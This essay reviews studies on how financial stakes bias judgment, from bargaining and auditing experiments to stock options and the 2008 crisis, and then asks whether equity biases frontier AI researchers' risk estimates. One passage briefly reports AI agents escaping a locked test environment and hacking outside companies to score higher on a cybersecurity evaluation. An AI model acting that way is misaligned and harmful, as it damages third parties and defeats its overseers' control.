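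Economists who study bargaining have long wondered why people go on strike or go to court when both sides would save money by settling early. One explanation is that each side sincerely overestimates the strength of its case. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favored their own side, and that pairs with larger biases had longer strikes. But the bias may not have caused the longer strikes, because stubborn people might both exaggerate their own case and refuse to compromise.

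Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer addressed this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew they had the same material. Before negotiating, each privately estimated what the judge had awarded and could earn a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual figure. Each also named a settlement they thought a neutral third party would consider fair.

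They then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. Each round without agreement cost both sides $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the defendant paid the judge's actual award of $30,560, or $3.06, and each side lost $2.50 in fees. Both therefore had good reason to guess the award correctly and to settle.

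The experimenters varied only whether participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony or after reading it and making their estimates. When participants knew their roles from the start, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned them later. The gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the award was also more than twice as wide. Stubborn people were equally likely to end up in either group, and the stakes were the same in both, so the difference must come from reading the evidence with a side already in mind. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for the difference in the two sides' perceptions.

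The effect is probably smaller than those figures suggest. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data shifted most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still considered the replication a success, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. That seems generous, because the replication supports the proposed mechanism better than it supports the size of the original result, and on its own it would not persuade a skeptic that the effect exists.

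Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen used a similar comparison in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client who knew less than they did, and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments. Others formed a view first and learned about the commission just before giving their advice. Advisers who had known from the start recommended the investment with the commission more often.

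Every adviser knew about the commission by the time she gave her advice, so advisers who cared only about money would have behaved the same way in both groups. Advisers who had already judged the other investment to be better could earn the commission only by going against their own opinion, which some were unwilling to do. Advisers who knew about the commission first could persuade themselves that the two investments were close, or that the one paying the commission was better, and then recommend it with a clear conscience.

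Timing also mattered in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Kunda describes. People reasoned more carefully if they expected to have to justify their judgments to others, but only if they had this expectation before they saw the evidence. It had no effect if it came after they had seen the evidence but before they gave their judgment.

### Ambiguous evidence and pay for accuracy

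A financial stake in an answer can bias a judgment even when people are also paid to be accurate. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Guy Mayraz had participants study charts of past wheat prices and predict a later price. He assigned some to be "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and others to be "bakers", who earned more if it was low. All participants also earned a bonus for accuracy, and their predictions did not affect the price. Farmers predicted higher prices than bakers who saw the same charts. A larger accuracy bonus did not shrink the difference, although paying for accuracy ought to offset a wish for a particular answer, at least if people control how hard they look.

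In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues report five experiments with 1,714 participants. Participants had to identify patterns, such as which way a set of stripes tilted. Some patterns meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money. Misreading a pattern did not reduce this risk, but participants were still less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it signaled a possible shock or loss.

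The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to read, which fits Kunda's view that people need some room to justify the answer they want. Higher pay for accuracy reduced the bias only in tasks where extra effort could make the pattern clearer. This may explain Mayraz's result, because studying a chart of past prices for longer does not reveal the next one.

Mayraz found wishful thinking among the farmers and bakers, who were hoping for extra earnings, but Engelmann and colleagues found that it disappeared when a pattern meant a monetary gain instead of a loss. They concluded that negative emotions such as anxiety are an important cause of wishful thinking. If they are right, people who fear losing wealth they already think of as theirs may be more prone to bias than people who hope for a bonus.

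Other researchers have looked for wishful thinking and found little. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu ran experiments in the 1990s on whether people judge events more likely when they want them to happen, and published the results as *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. Kai Barron reported in 2021 that people who received good and bad news about their chances of winning money gave about equal weight to both. Participants in these studies mostly dealt with well-defined probabilities, which leave little room for interpretation. That might explain the difference, but it is an explanation after the fact. The evidence suggests that money biases some estimates but not others.

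### Moral seduction

A laboratory task usually takes an hour or two, but a professional may serve the same client for years. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed that small biased judgments can build up over such a period into serious misconduct, a process they called moral seduction. They wrote after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and their main example was the outside auditor, whom a company pays to check its accounts on behalf of investors.

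In their example, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is only just permissible. The next year the client goes slightly beyond what the rules permit, and the auditor says nothing, because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third year she approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year she and the client are covering up what they have done. She never decided to become corrupt, but being honest became harder each year.

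Several pressures make the early steps easy. The auditor only accepts or rejects accounts that others have written, and people are more willing to approve someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves. If she objects, she is certain to lose income and goodwill immediately, while going along only risks disgrace later, and people facing that choice tend to take the risk. She also has to justify herself mainly to clients and bosses whose views she already knows, which encourages her to find reasons for what they want. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal group whose job was to hold its staff to high standards, but senior managers overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

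Moore and colleagues offered the four-year sequence as a hypothesis and did not follow any real auditor through it. Experiments support some of its steps, but studies of auditing itself disagree about whether high consulting fees biased audits. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66 percent of their revenue from services other than auditing, such as consulting. Deliberate fraud also occurs. US regulators found that Arthur Andersen had conspired to hide accurate figures about another client, Waste Management.

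Moral seduction is hard to confirm or rule out in a single case. In 2000, officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, searched for an email or memo that would prove an auditor had knowingly slanted an audit. Moore and colleagues objected that a person with an unconscious bias would never write such a memo. They compared the search to trying to prove that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. The objection is a good one, but it also means that the absence of a memo is no evidence for their theory. To test the theory, researchers have to compare groups of people with different incentives, as medical researchers compare smokers with non-smokers.

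Nelson, an accounting researcher, argued in a published reply that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Reform may be sound policy, but their argument does not fill the gaps in the evidence that Nelson pointed out.

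### Experts and people who know about the bias

Professionals often say that their training and ethics keep a personal stake from biasing their judgment. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000 that accountants "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being".

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two standard risk assessment instruments. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed,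 a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 percent of the time.

The differences were largest on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires the expert to judge someone's character. They were smaller on an instrument that relies mainly on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions. A more rigid method therefore seems to have reduced the bias, though expertise did not prevent it. The experts' fee did not depend on their scores, so the study also shows that bias can arise without direct payment for a particular answer. The experts may have felt loyal to the side that hired them, or hoped for more work from it. Murrie and colleagues reported the effect only among some experts, so the study does not show that every expert is biased.

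Less direct evidence about other professions is consistent with this. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found lawyers and law students, on average, prone to self-serving judgments of fairness when they represented a client. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a study of real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable to their own, and each side tended to choose districts whose salaries supported its position. However, the negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides, and Autor points out that they could have chosen those districts deliberately, as a bargaining strategy.

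Expertise may even help a biased person dismiss evidence. An expert knows more legitimate objections to a study than a layperson does, so she can find a respectable reason to reject almost any result she dislikes. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people judge risks, says some research has found that expert scientists at least sometimes bend careful evaluations of evidence toward conclusions they favor.

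Knowing about the bias does not appear to help much either. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff explained it to participants in the motorcycle case before the negotiation. Participants then expected their opponents to be biased, but their own estimates were no less biased. Emily Pronin and colleagues similarly found in 2002 that most people rated themselves as less susceptible than others to a list of common biases. Kunda describes a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people with firm views about the death penalty judged research more harshly when it went against those views. Telling them to be objective and unbiased made no difference.

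In the same experiment, the bias went away when the researchers asked people how they would have judged each study if it had reached the opposite result. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) similarly found that, in the motorcycle case, participants asked to list the weaknesses in their own side's argument before negotiating showed much less bias than others did. People seem able to correct a bias by doing a specific task that makes them look at the other side. Resolving to be honest works much less well, probably because they already believe that they are.

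In 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues, participants believed their own biased reports. Affiliation with an interested party influenced their private judgments about as much as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective.

### Small stakes, short tasks and retractions

Most of these experiments used small sums. A plaintiff in the motorcycle case could win at most $10 in the negotiation, while a researcher at a frontier lab may have a million times as much at stake. Moore and colleagues predicted that bias grows with the incentive, which would make the researcher's bias larger. Kunda's account suggests a different possibility. If wanting a particular answer mainly determines which question a person asks, a small stake may be enough to do that, and the size of the bias then depends mostly on how ambiguous the evidence is. A very large stake might also make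 a person more suspicious of her own motives. Experiments with $10 stakes cannot show which of these possibilities is right.

The tasks were also short, and many participants were students with no experience of the work they were imitating. A professional has time to correct mistakes, colleagues who may notice them, and a reputation to protect. All three could reduce the bias, though according to the moral seduction account, time and colleagues sometimes make it worse. Autor adds that participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted to see. The forensic experts seem less likely to have done so, because they thought they were doing paid work on real cases.

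The experiments measure bias by comparing people with opposite stakes, which limits what they can show about any individual. If farmers predict a price of 110 and bakers predict 100, the stakes have biased at least one group, but the gap does not show which one, or what either would have predicted with no stake. When a company's employees all gain from the same answer, no group inside the company has the opposite stake, so the employees could share a bias without disagreeing.

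A retraction in the neighboring field of dishonesty research gives a further reason for caution. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a 2012 paper claiming that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom, after outside analysts found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments. Max Bazerman was one of the paper's five co-authors, though other co-authors had supplied those data. He also co-wrote the 2006 paper on moral seduction, which is a theoretical argument with no experiment, and the 2010 experiments on private judgments. Other teams produced the motorcycle case, the wheat forecasts, the commission experiment, the forensic study and the experiments on threats. Of these, the motorcycle case has had a close replication by an independent team, which found a much smaller effect.

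## Evidence from companies that pay employees in stock

Researchers can't assign fortunes at random, so to study larger stakes they have looked at companies whose staff already had a lot of money to lose. The sums and careers are real, but people with large stakes usually differ from others in several ways, and it is hard to tell which difference matters. The most useful studies concern accounting violations and the 2008 financial crisis.

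### Stock options at companies that misreported

Overstating profits usually raises a company's share price. Employees with options gain while the overstatement lasts, and an employee who exposes it can expect her own options to lose value. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies grant ordinary employees more options while misreporting, and whether misreporting companies that grant more options are less likely to face a whistleblower.

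Call and colleagues used a Stanford database of shareholder lawsuits to find companies accused of misreporting between 1996 and 2011. According to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), the sample had 784 cases at 663 companies, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations. The control group was every other company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay. Companies do not separately report options granted to ordinary employees, so researchers must infer the figure from company totals. Call and colleagues expressed the grants as a percentage of the company's outstanding shares. Posner (2016) gives the averages.

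| Companies | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of stock outstanding |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, from the start of the violation until its discovery | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after the violation became public | 1.67% |
| Control group | 1.62% |

Accused companies where an employee went to a regulator or the press had granted options on 1.37 percent of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44 percent at those where nobody did. (Both figures are below the 2.49 percent in the table, so they must come from a somewhat different sample or period.) The gap was similar for options that employees had accumulated over the years: 3.47 percent of shares at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14 percent at companies without one.

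### Whether the options bought silence

Rajgopal told the *Wall Street Journal* that companies "compensate you for not speaking up". This explanation claims both that managers grant options to keep employees quiet and that the options succeed in doing so. Either could be true without the other. Options might discourage whistleblowing even if managers never thought about it, so the second claim is the important one for labs that grant equity for ordinary reasons.

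The evidence on whether managers used grants to buy employees' silence is mixed. Grants rose during the violations and fell once the violations became public, which is consistent with that motive. But the accused companies were already granting more than the control group before the violations began, by 0.55 percentage points. The difference during the violations was 0.87 points, so most of it probably has another cause. The later fall in grants is also ambiguous, because a company in a scandal may hire fewer people and therefore grant fewer options.

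Sloan's *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016) called the evidence largely circumstantial and suggested two other explanations. A company short of cash has a reason to pay its staff in options and a separate reason to exaggerate its profits. A company that has inflated its share price can also pay staff cheaply with overvalued options, whether or not its managers worry about whistleblowers.

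Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested both explanations on a related question, using 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016 and not limiting the sample to companies accused of fraud. Companies that gave ordinary employees more options did more to inflate their reported earnings, for example by offering customers unusually easy credit or by overproducing goods to lower the recorded cost of each unit. Neither a shortage of cash nor an inflated share price explained this. The pattern was weaker at companies with more independent boards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) also describes results that point to closer scrutiny of a company's reporting when its ordinary employees receive large grants.

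These results make Sloan's alternatives less likely, but they concern earnings, not whistleblowing. Holderness and colleagues also could not tell whether employees had made earnings look better on their own initiative or on instructions from executives.

The whistleblowing figures also have problems. A large company has more employees who might report it, and it may also grant a smaller percentage of its shares, so the averages could differ even if options had no effect on whether employees report misconduct. Statistical controls can correct for company size, but not for things researchers cannot measure well, such as culture. According to the study's press release, companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay in stock. Employees at such companies might stay silent because they fear their bosses.

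The sample could also hide part of a real effect because it includes only companies that somebody sued. If options kept a company's staff so quiet that its misreporting never came to light, that company would count as honest and might be in the control group.

Call and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe why employees did or did not report, and they too described their evidence as circumstantial. Rajgopal went further in the press release, saying that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. At companies accused of misreporting, large option grants and employee silence tend to occur together, but the data do not show how many of the silent employees would have spoken up with fewer options, or how many knew that anything was wrong.

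### What mortgage staff did with their own money

Before 2008, banks and investment firms bundled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the repayments, a business called securitization. Many of these claims lost much of their value when US house prices collapsed. Some people in the business had ridiculed the products in private, calling them garbage in emails that surfaced in later lawsuits. The emails suggest that Wall Street expected the crash and kept selling anyway.

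In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether securitization staff expected a housing crash by looking at the homes they bought for themselves. A trader who expects a crash may keep quiet at work to protect his bonus, but that gives him no reason to put his own savings into a second house. Cheng and colleagues considered home purchases a better guide to belief than trades in an employer's stock, which people may hold out of loyalty.

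They chose 400 mid-level securitization managers from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006, deliberately including many from companies at the center of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who worked for similar financial companies but did not cover homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not practice real estate law. They used public records to trace the homes that each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

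The securitization managers neither sold off their homes before the crash nor avoided buying more, though they should have done at least one if they had known what was coming. In 2005, per 100 homeowners in each group, securitization managers sold 2.4 homes without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for analysts and 6.0 for lawyers, and made 12.1 purchases of second or more expensive homes, compared with 7.0 for analysts and 8.2 for lawyers. After adjustments for age and existing second homes, the difference in purchases from analysts was statistically significant, but the difference from lawyers was not.

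The managers' purchases exceeded the analysts' by more in Southern California, where prices rose and fell furthest, than in New York, though the California sample was small. Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's housing returns with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. By this measure, trading lowered the securitization managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than it lowered the analysts'. Within the securitization group, people who worked for issuers of the securities did about 6 percentage points worse than people who worked for investors. Employees of the companies whose stock fell most in the crisis also did worse than employees of the companies that held up best.

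Securitization managers did not buy more cautiously relative to their incomes than the other groups, and they sold many of their expensive homes within a few years, often after losing their jobs. They apparently expected their high incomes to continue. This is evidence against the possibility that they expected prices to fall but bought expensive homes anyway because they earned more during the boom. Their down payments were about the same size as the other groups', and they showed no special preference for states where a borrower can more easily walk away from a mortgage.

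All this suggests that the managers sincerely but wrongly believed house prices would hold up. If they had knowingly concealed a coming crash from their customers, they would have protected themselves, and on average they did not. The emails are consistent with this, because someone can despise a particular batch of mortgages and still believe that prices across the country will hold up. The data do not rule out concealment by some individuals. They also do not cover the managers' other investments, so a few could have bought homes while betting against housing elsewhere.

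The study provides much less evidence about the effect of pay. Cheng and colleagues did not compare managers who did the same job under different pay arrangements, so they could not measure how stock or bonuses changed anyone's beliefs. They noted that badly designed pay would be expected to create false optimism if it distorted people's judgment, but that their tests could not separate this from other causes; even a careful person with no financial stake might have missed the bubble.

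Securitization managers bought more homes than analysts did, which an unforeseeable crash would not explain. The managers were more optimistic or more willing to take risks, perhaps because of motivated reasoning, because the business attracted people who were already optimistic about housing, or because colleagues reinforced each other's confidence. Cheng and colleagues concluded that changing Wall Street pay, for example by granting more restricted stock, might not be enough to prevent another crisis.

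### The argument that equity makes staff careful

There is a serious argument that equity encourages employees to look for problems and report them, rather than to stay silent or hope for good news, as described so far. An accident bad enough to destroy a company would also destroy its employees' stock. An evaluator with $10 million in shares would lose that money as well as her job, while one paid only a salary would lose just the job. The evaluator with shares may also have most of her wealth in one company, whereas an outside investor can spread his across hundreds. That should make her more cautious than the other shareholders would like.

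Vesting and lock-ups strengthen the argument, because they can keep employees from selling before an accident happens. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes a similar argument about reporting fraud. Shareholders do best in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it gets out of control, so employees with stock should be more willing to report one. But the article then cites Call and colleagues as evidence that stock options have the opposite effect in practice.

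*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested a version of the argument on bank chief executives. If large stakes make people careful, banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have taken fewer of the risks that proved disastrous in 2007 and 2008.

### Bank chief executives in the 2008 crisis

Fahlenbrach and Stulz had complete pay data for the chief executives of 95 US banks and other financial companies at the end of 2006. The median chief executive held $35.6 million in his employer's stock and options, more than eight times his total pay for the year. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held about $1.06 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million, and both companies collapsed in 2008.

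Banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did not do better in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how many dollars each chief executive gained when the bank's share price rose by 1 percent, and compared this with the return on the bank's stock from July 2007 to December 2008. After they accounted for the bank's size and some other characteristics, a stake nearly five times as large was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. When they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares, the relationship was still negative but no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that large stakes made returns worse is fairly weak.

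The chief executives also kept their shares as the crisis approached and lost enormous sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that they had taken risks they believed were good for shareholders and had not expected the crash. This fits the evidence from the mortgage managers' homes, but it is weaker evidence of what the executives believed. A chief executive who fears a fall in the stock may still keep his shares, because selling a large block could frighten investors and cause the fall. Cheng and colleagues set aside trades in employers' stock because loyalty might have influenced them, and loyalty could affect a chief executive even more.

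Other researchers doubted that chief executives' losses in the crisis showed their pay was not to blame. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) contrast the findings of Fahlenbrach and Stulz with earlier work on Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which concluded that a role for pay "should not be dismissed but rather taken seriously". Before the two companies collapsed, their executives had taken out large sums through cash bonuses and share sales. People who have already made a fortune may accept more risk with the money they still have at stake.

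Another weakness of the comparison across banks is that risky growth could explain both the large stakes and the later losses. A chief executive's stake in 2006 was worth more if his bank's share price had risen for years, and some banks' share prices had risen partly because the banks took the risks that later ruined them. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for the share price gain in 2006, but the boom had lasted much longer. The study also has no group of chief executives without stock, so it cannot show how such executives would have behaved.

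The executives' beliefs matter more than the exact correlation to the argument that equity makes staff careful. A billion-dollar stake gives someone a strong reason to avoid a danger he recognizes, but it does not ensure that he recognizes it.

### Harm to the company and harm to others

Even an employee who judges the danger correctly may favor a release that is bad for the world. Suppose a company worth V is considering releasing a new model. The release has a 99 percent chance of raising the company's value by 20 percent and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the company and does harm worth 100V to other people. The shareholders' expected gain is 0.99 × 0.2V − 0.01 × V, or 0.188V, while the expected loss to others is 0.01 × 100V, or V.

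Shareholders should therefore want the release, although it leaves people as a whole worse off by 0.812V. Shareholders lose everything in the disaster, as in the argument for equity, but they cannot lose more than that, so their stock reflects only about one percent of the total damage. The calculation leaves out any benefit to people outside the company. If a successful release were worth more than about 0.82V to those people, it would be worthwhile even with the 1 percent risk.

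The conflict depends on how the harm is divided between the company and everyone else. Shareholders in this example gain from the release as long as the chance of disaster is below 16.7 percent, however much it would harm others. If everyone's losses counted, the acceptable chance would fall quickly as the harm to others grew.

| Harm to others in a disaster | Highest acceptable chance of disaster, counting everyone |
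|---|---|
| 0.1V | 15.4% |
| 1V | 9.1% |
| 10V | 1.8% |
| 100V | 0.2% |

Shareholders and the public would agree about almost every release if the harm to others were 0.1V. If it were 100V, they would disagree whenever the chance of disaster was between 0.2 and 16.7 percent, a range that includes the example's 1 percent. At a 1 percent chance, they disagree only if the harm to others exceeds 18.8V.

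An employee with most of her wealth in the company would be more cautious than these shareholders. Suppose she has $10 million in stock and $1 million elsewhere, and would accept an even chance of doubling or halving her total wealth. A successful release raises her wealth from $11 million to $13 million, and a disaster leaves her with $1 million. She would then oppose the release if she thought the chance of disaster was above about 6.5 percent. The argument is right that a concentrated stake makes her careful, but her limit is still more than 30 times the 0.2 percent that would be acceptable if everyone's losses counted.

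She may have reasons to be more careful than that. If the disaster could kill her or her family, she has far more to lose than her shares. But she would have that reason on a fixed salary too, and the stock adds a financial reason to accept the risk.

The argument for equity works best when most of the harm falls on the company. A model that gives paying customers bad answers drives them away, and a theft of the company's secrets hurts its shareholders first. An employee who wants to protect her stock will then usually make the decision that is best for everyone. The argument gets stronger as a company becomes more valuable, because it has more to lose. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, harm of 100 times its value would be $150 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. An accident that destroyed the company and did $1 trillion of harm to others would be well within the range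 where shareholders and the public agree.

But a very harmful accident may not destroy the company that caused it. Victims may be unable to prove which model was responsible, and courts may award much less than the full damage. If an accident costs others $1 trillion and the company $10 billion, the company bears about 1 percent of the harm, as in the example with 100V. A high valuation then gives little protection, because most of that value is not at risk.

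The argument also assumes that an employee can affect the outcome. Holderness and colleagues mention the economist Paul Oyer, who described stock for ordinary employees as "incentives" with no incentive effects, because one person's work rarely moves the share price. They found that the link between employee options and earnings made to look better was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence. An evaluator whose report could stop a release has more influence than most, so she has stronger reasons than an ordinary employee both to prevent a company-ending accident and to hope for a clean result.

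## Whether equity biases AI researchers in particular

There does not appear to be a published study of whether equity changes AI researchers' estimates of risk. People who believe it does are extrapolating from laboratory experiments and from other professions. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Researchers hold a lot of equity compared with the rest of their wealth.
2. The equity loses value if the company stops or slows its work.
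3. When evidence is ambiguous, people's judgments shift toward the answer that pays them.
4. Evidence about AI risk is ambiguous, and researchers find out late, if ever, whether they were right.
5. Nothing else offsets the pull of the money.

If all five are true, researchers at frontier labs underestimate the danger of what they build.

### How well the premises hold up

Anthropic's staff hold an average of about $44 million in equity at the offer price, more than 60 times the chief executive's annual salary. Researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind receive shares in listed companies and can normally sell them as they vest, so they can choose to keep less of their wealth tied to their employer.

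A large holding does not always create a strong bias. If people care about percentage changes in their wealth, a 5 percent fall matters as much to someone with $100 million as to someone with $1 million. If money stops mattering once a person can retire in comfort, a fall matters least to the richest staff and most to a recent hire whose grant would pay for a house. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, leans toward the second view. In a comment on Vojta Kovarik's online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, he guessed that quite a few senior colleagues no longer work for financial gain and that very capable people who care mainly about money quit after a few years. But he is only one insider, and people who no longer work for money may still hate to lose it.

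It is safe to assume that equity would lose value if Anthropic stopped altogether, since the company sells little besides its models. It is less certain that equity would lose value if the company only slowed down. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The shares rose more than 10 percent that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares were recovering from a slide the week before and Reuters had reported that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about encryption. But a researcher's bias depends on what she expects to happen to the price, so if she thinks delays hurt the stock, she will hope for clean test results even if she is wrong about investors.

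Laboratory experiments provide reasonably good evidence that people's judgments shift toward their own interests, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The studies of mortgage managers and bank executives also found sincere overoptimism among people with a great deal to lose, but they could not show that pay caused it.

The premise about ambiguity looks strongest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, says experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilization is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. Xerxes, a Google DeepMind employee, says part of the difficulty is that researchers can test whether a model behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Zvi quotes both in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

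Some safety judgments do get quick feedback, however. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anyone at OpenAI who had thought such an escape very unlikely quickly got evidence against that view. Nobody gets similar feedback on an estimate of the chance of extinction, so equity can probably bias long-range forecasts more than judgments about how the next model will behave in a test.

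The premise that nothing offsets the money is false, because a safety researcher can build a career on finding dangers, and approving a model that then causes a disaster could ruin her reputation. It is more plausible that equity still lowers her risk estimates despite these pressures, but it doesn't follow that the estimates are too low. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, her professional interests push her estimate up to 15 percent, and her equity pulls it back to 12 percent. The equity has biased her downward, but she still overestimates the risk.

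### The objection that researchers would die too

A researcher's shares would be of no use to her if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, so she has a strong personal reason to judge safety questions correctly. That reason is stronger when a given decision removes more of the risk.

Suppose the evaluator would lose $500,000 if a delay lowered the share price, and the delay would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. Suppose also that she would pay $100,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of her own death. If she cared only about herself, she should oppose the delay, because it would cost her five times what it is worth to her. Her odds of influencing the decision do not change this, since they scale both sums equally. But if she values more than four other lives as highly as her own, she should support the delay. Most people with a family would reach that number without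 counting the other eight billion people at risk.

The objection therefore works well against the idea that researchers knowingly trade lives for stock, but less well against bias, which would affect the researcher's estimate of one in a thousand before she compares anything. If she persuades herself that the delay would cut the chance of extinction by only one in a million, its value for her own survival falls to $100. She could then care deeply about a thousand other people and still decide that the delay isn't worth $500,000.

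Fear of death might even lower her estimate. Like the participants facing electric shocks in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, she could fail to see evidence of a threat, in this case to herself and her family. This bias would not come from equity, and it would also affect people outside the labs.

### The objection that one person cannot move the share price

Most researchers have almost no effect on their company's value, so they gain nothing by skewing an estimate, which is a good reason to doubt that many do it deliberately. But motivated reasoning does not seem to require influence, since Mayraz found wishful thinking in people whose predictions could not affect the price of wheat. A researcher with little influence may even have less reason to resist bias, because she loses nothing by believing what she would like to be true if her estimate will not affect anything.

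One employee can occasionally matter to investors. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of extinction, The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that his warning could complicate the company's listing. Anthropic still listed about ten weeks later at roughly $1.5 trillion, so any damage was limited.

### The objection that shareholders are among the loudest critics

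Amodei owns billions of dollars of Anthropic stock. On the day he announced the six-week delay, he also urged Congress to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily. This counts heavily against any strong version of the argument that equity blinds people to danger.

Equity may still have a weaker effect, so that someone who would otherwise put the risk at 20 percent might put it at 15 and still sound the alarm. A general warning that advanced AI is dangerous also costs a lab's shareholders little and may even make its products sound impressive. Most public warnings by lab staff are of this kind, rather than warnings that the lab's next model is not ready, which cost shareholders more. Anthropic's delay was an exception, and so was OpenAI's in September.

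### Other reasons for low estimates

People who think AI is very dangerous may avoid working at a lab. Kovarik describes how this could lead a company to act recklessly even if none of its employees are reckless. In his example, a company does better financially by taking a 10 percent chance of destroying the world than by accepting the certain loss of 20 percent of its market share. If opinions about the risk vary and the company hires people who think it is low, its staff will sincerely approve of the gamble. The company might also favor applicants who are reluctant to speak up. All of this could happen without any manager planning it. Kovarik presents it as a possibility and doesn't claim to know how much it matters.

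Differences in who takes jobs at a lab can greatly change the average opinion there. Suppose half of all qualified researchers put the risk at 2 percent and half at 18 percent, for an average of 10 percent. If the worried half are only a quarter as likely to take a job at a lab, the average among those hired is 5.2 percent. This difference could arise without anyone changing their mind, even if the lab paid everyone in cash.

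Gao said that selective hiring at OpenAI was "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. Departures like those of Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, lower the average estimate of extinction risk among the people who remain. Gao also guessed, without survey data, that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff did not take extinction risk from AI seriously. His guess suggests that many employees have never made the kind of estimate that equity is supposed to bias.

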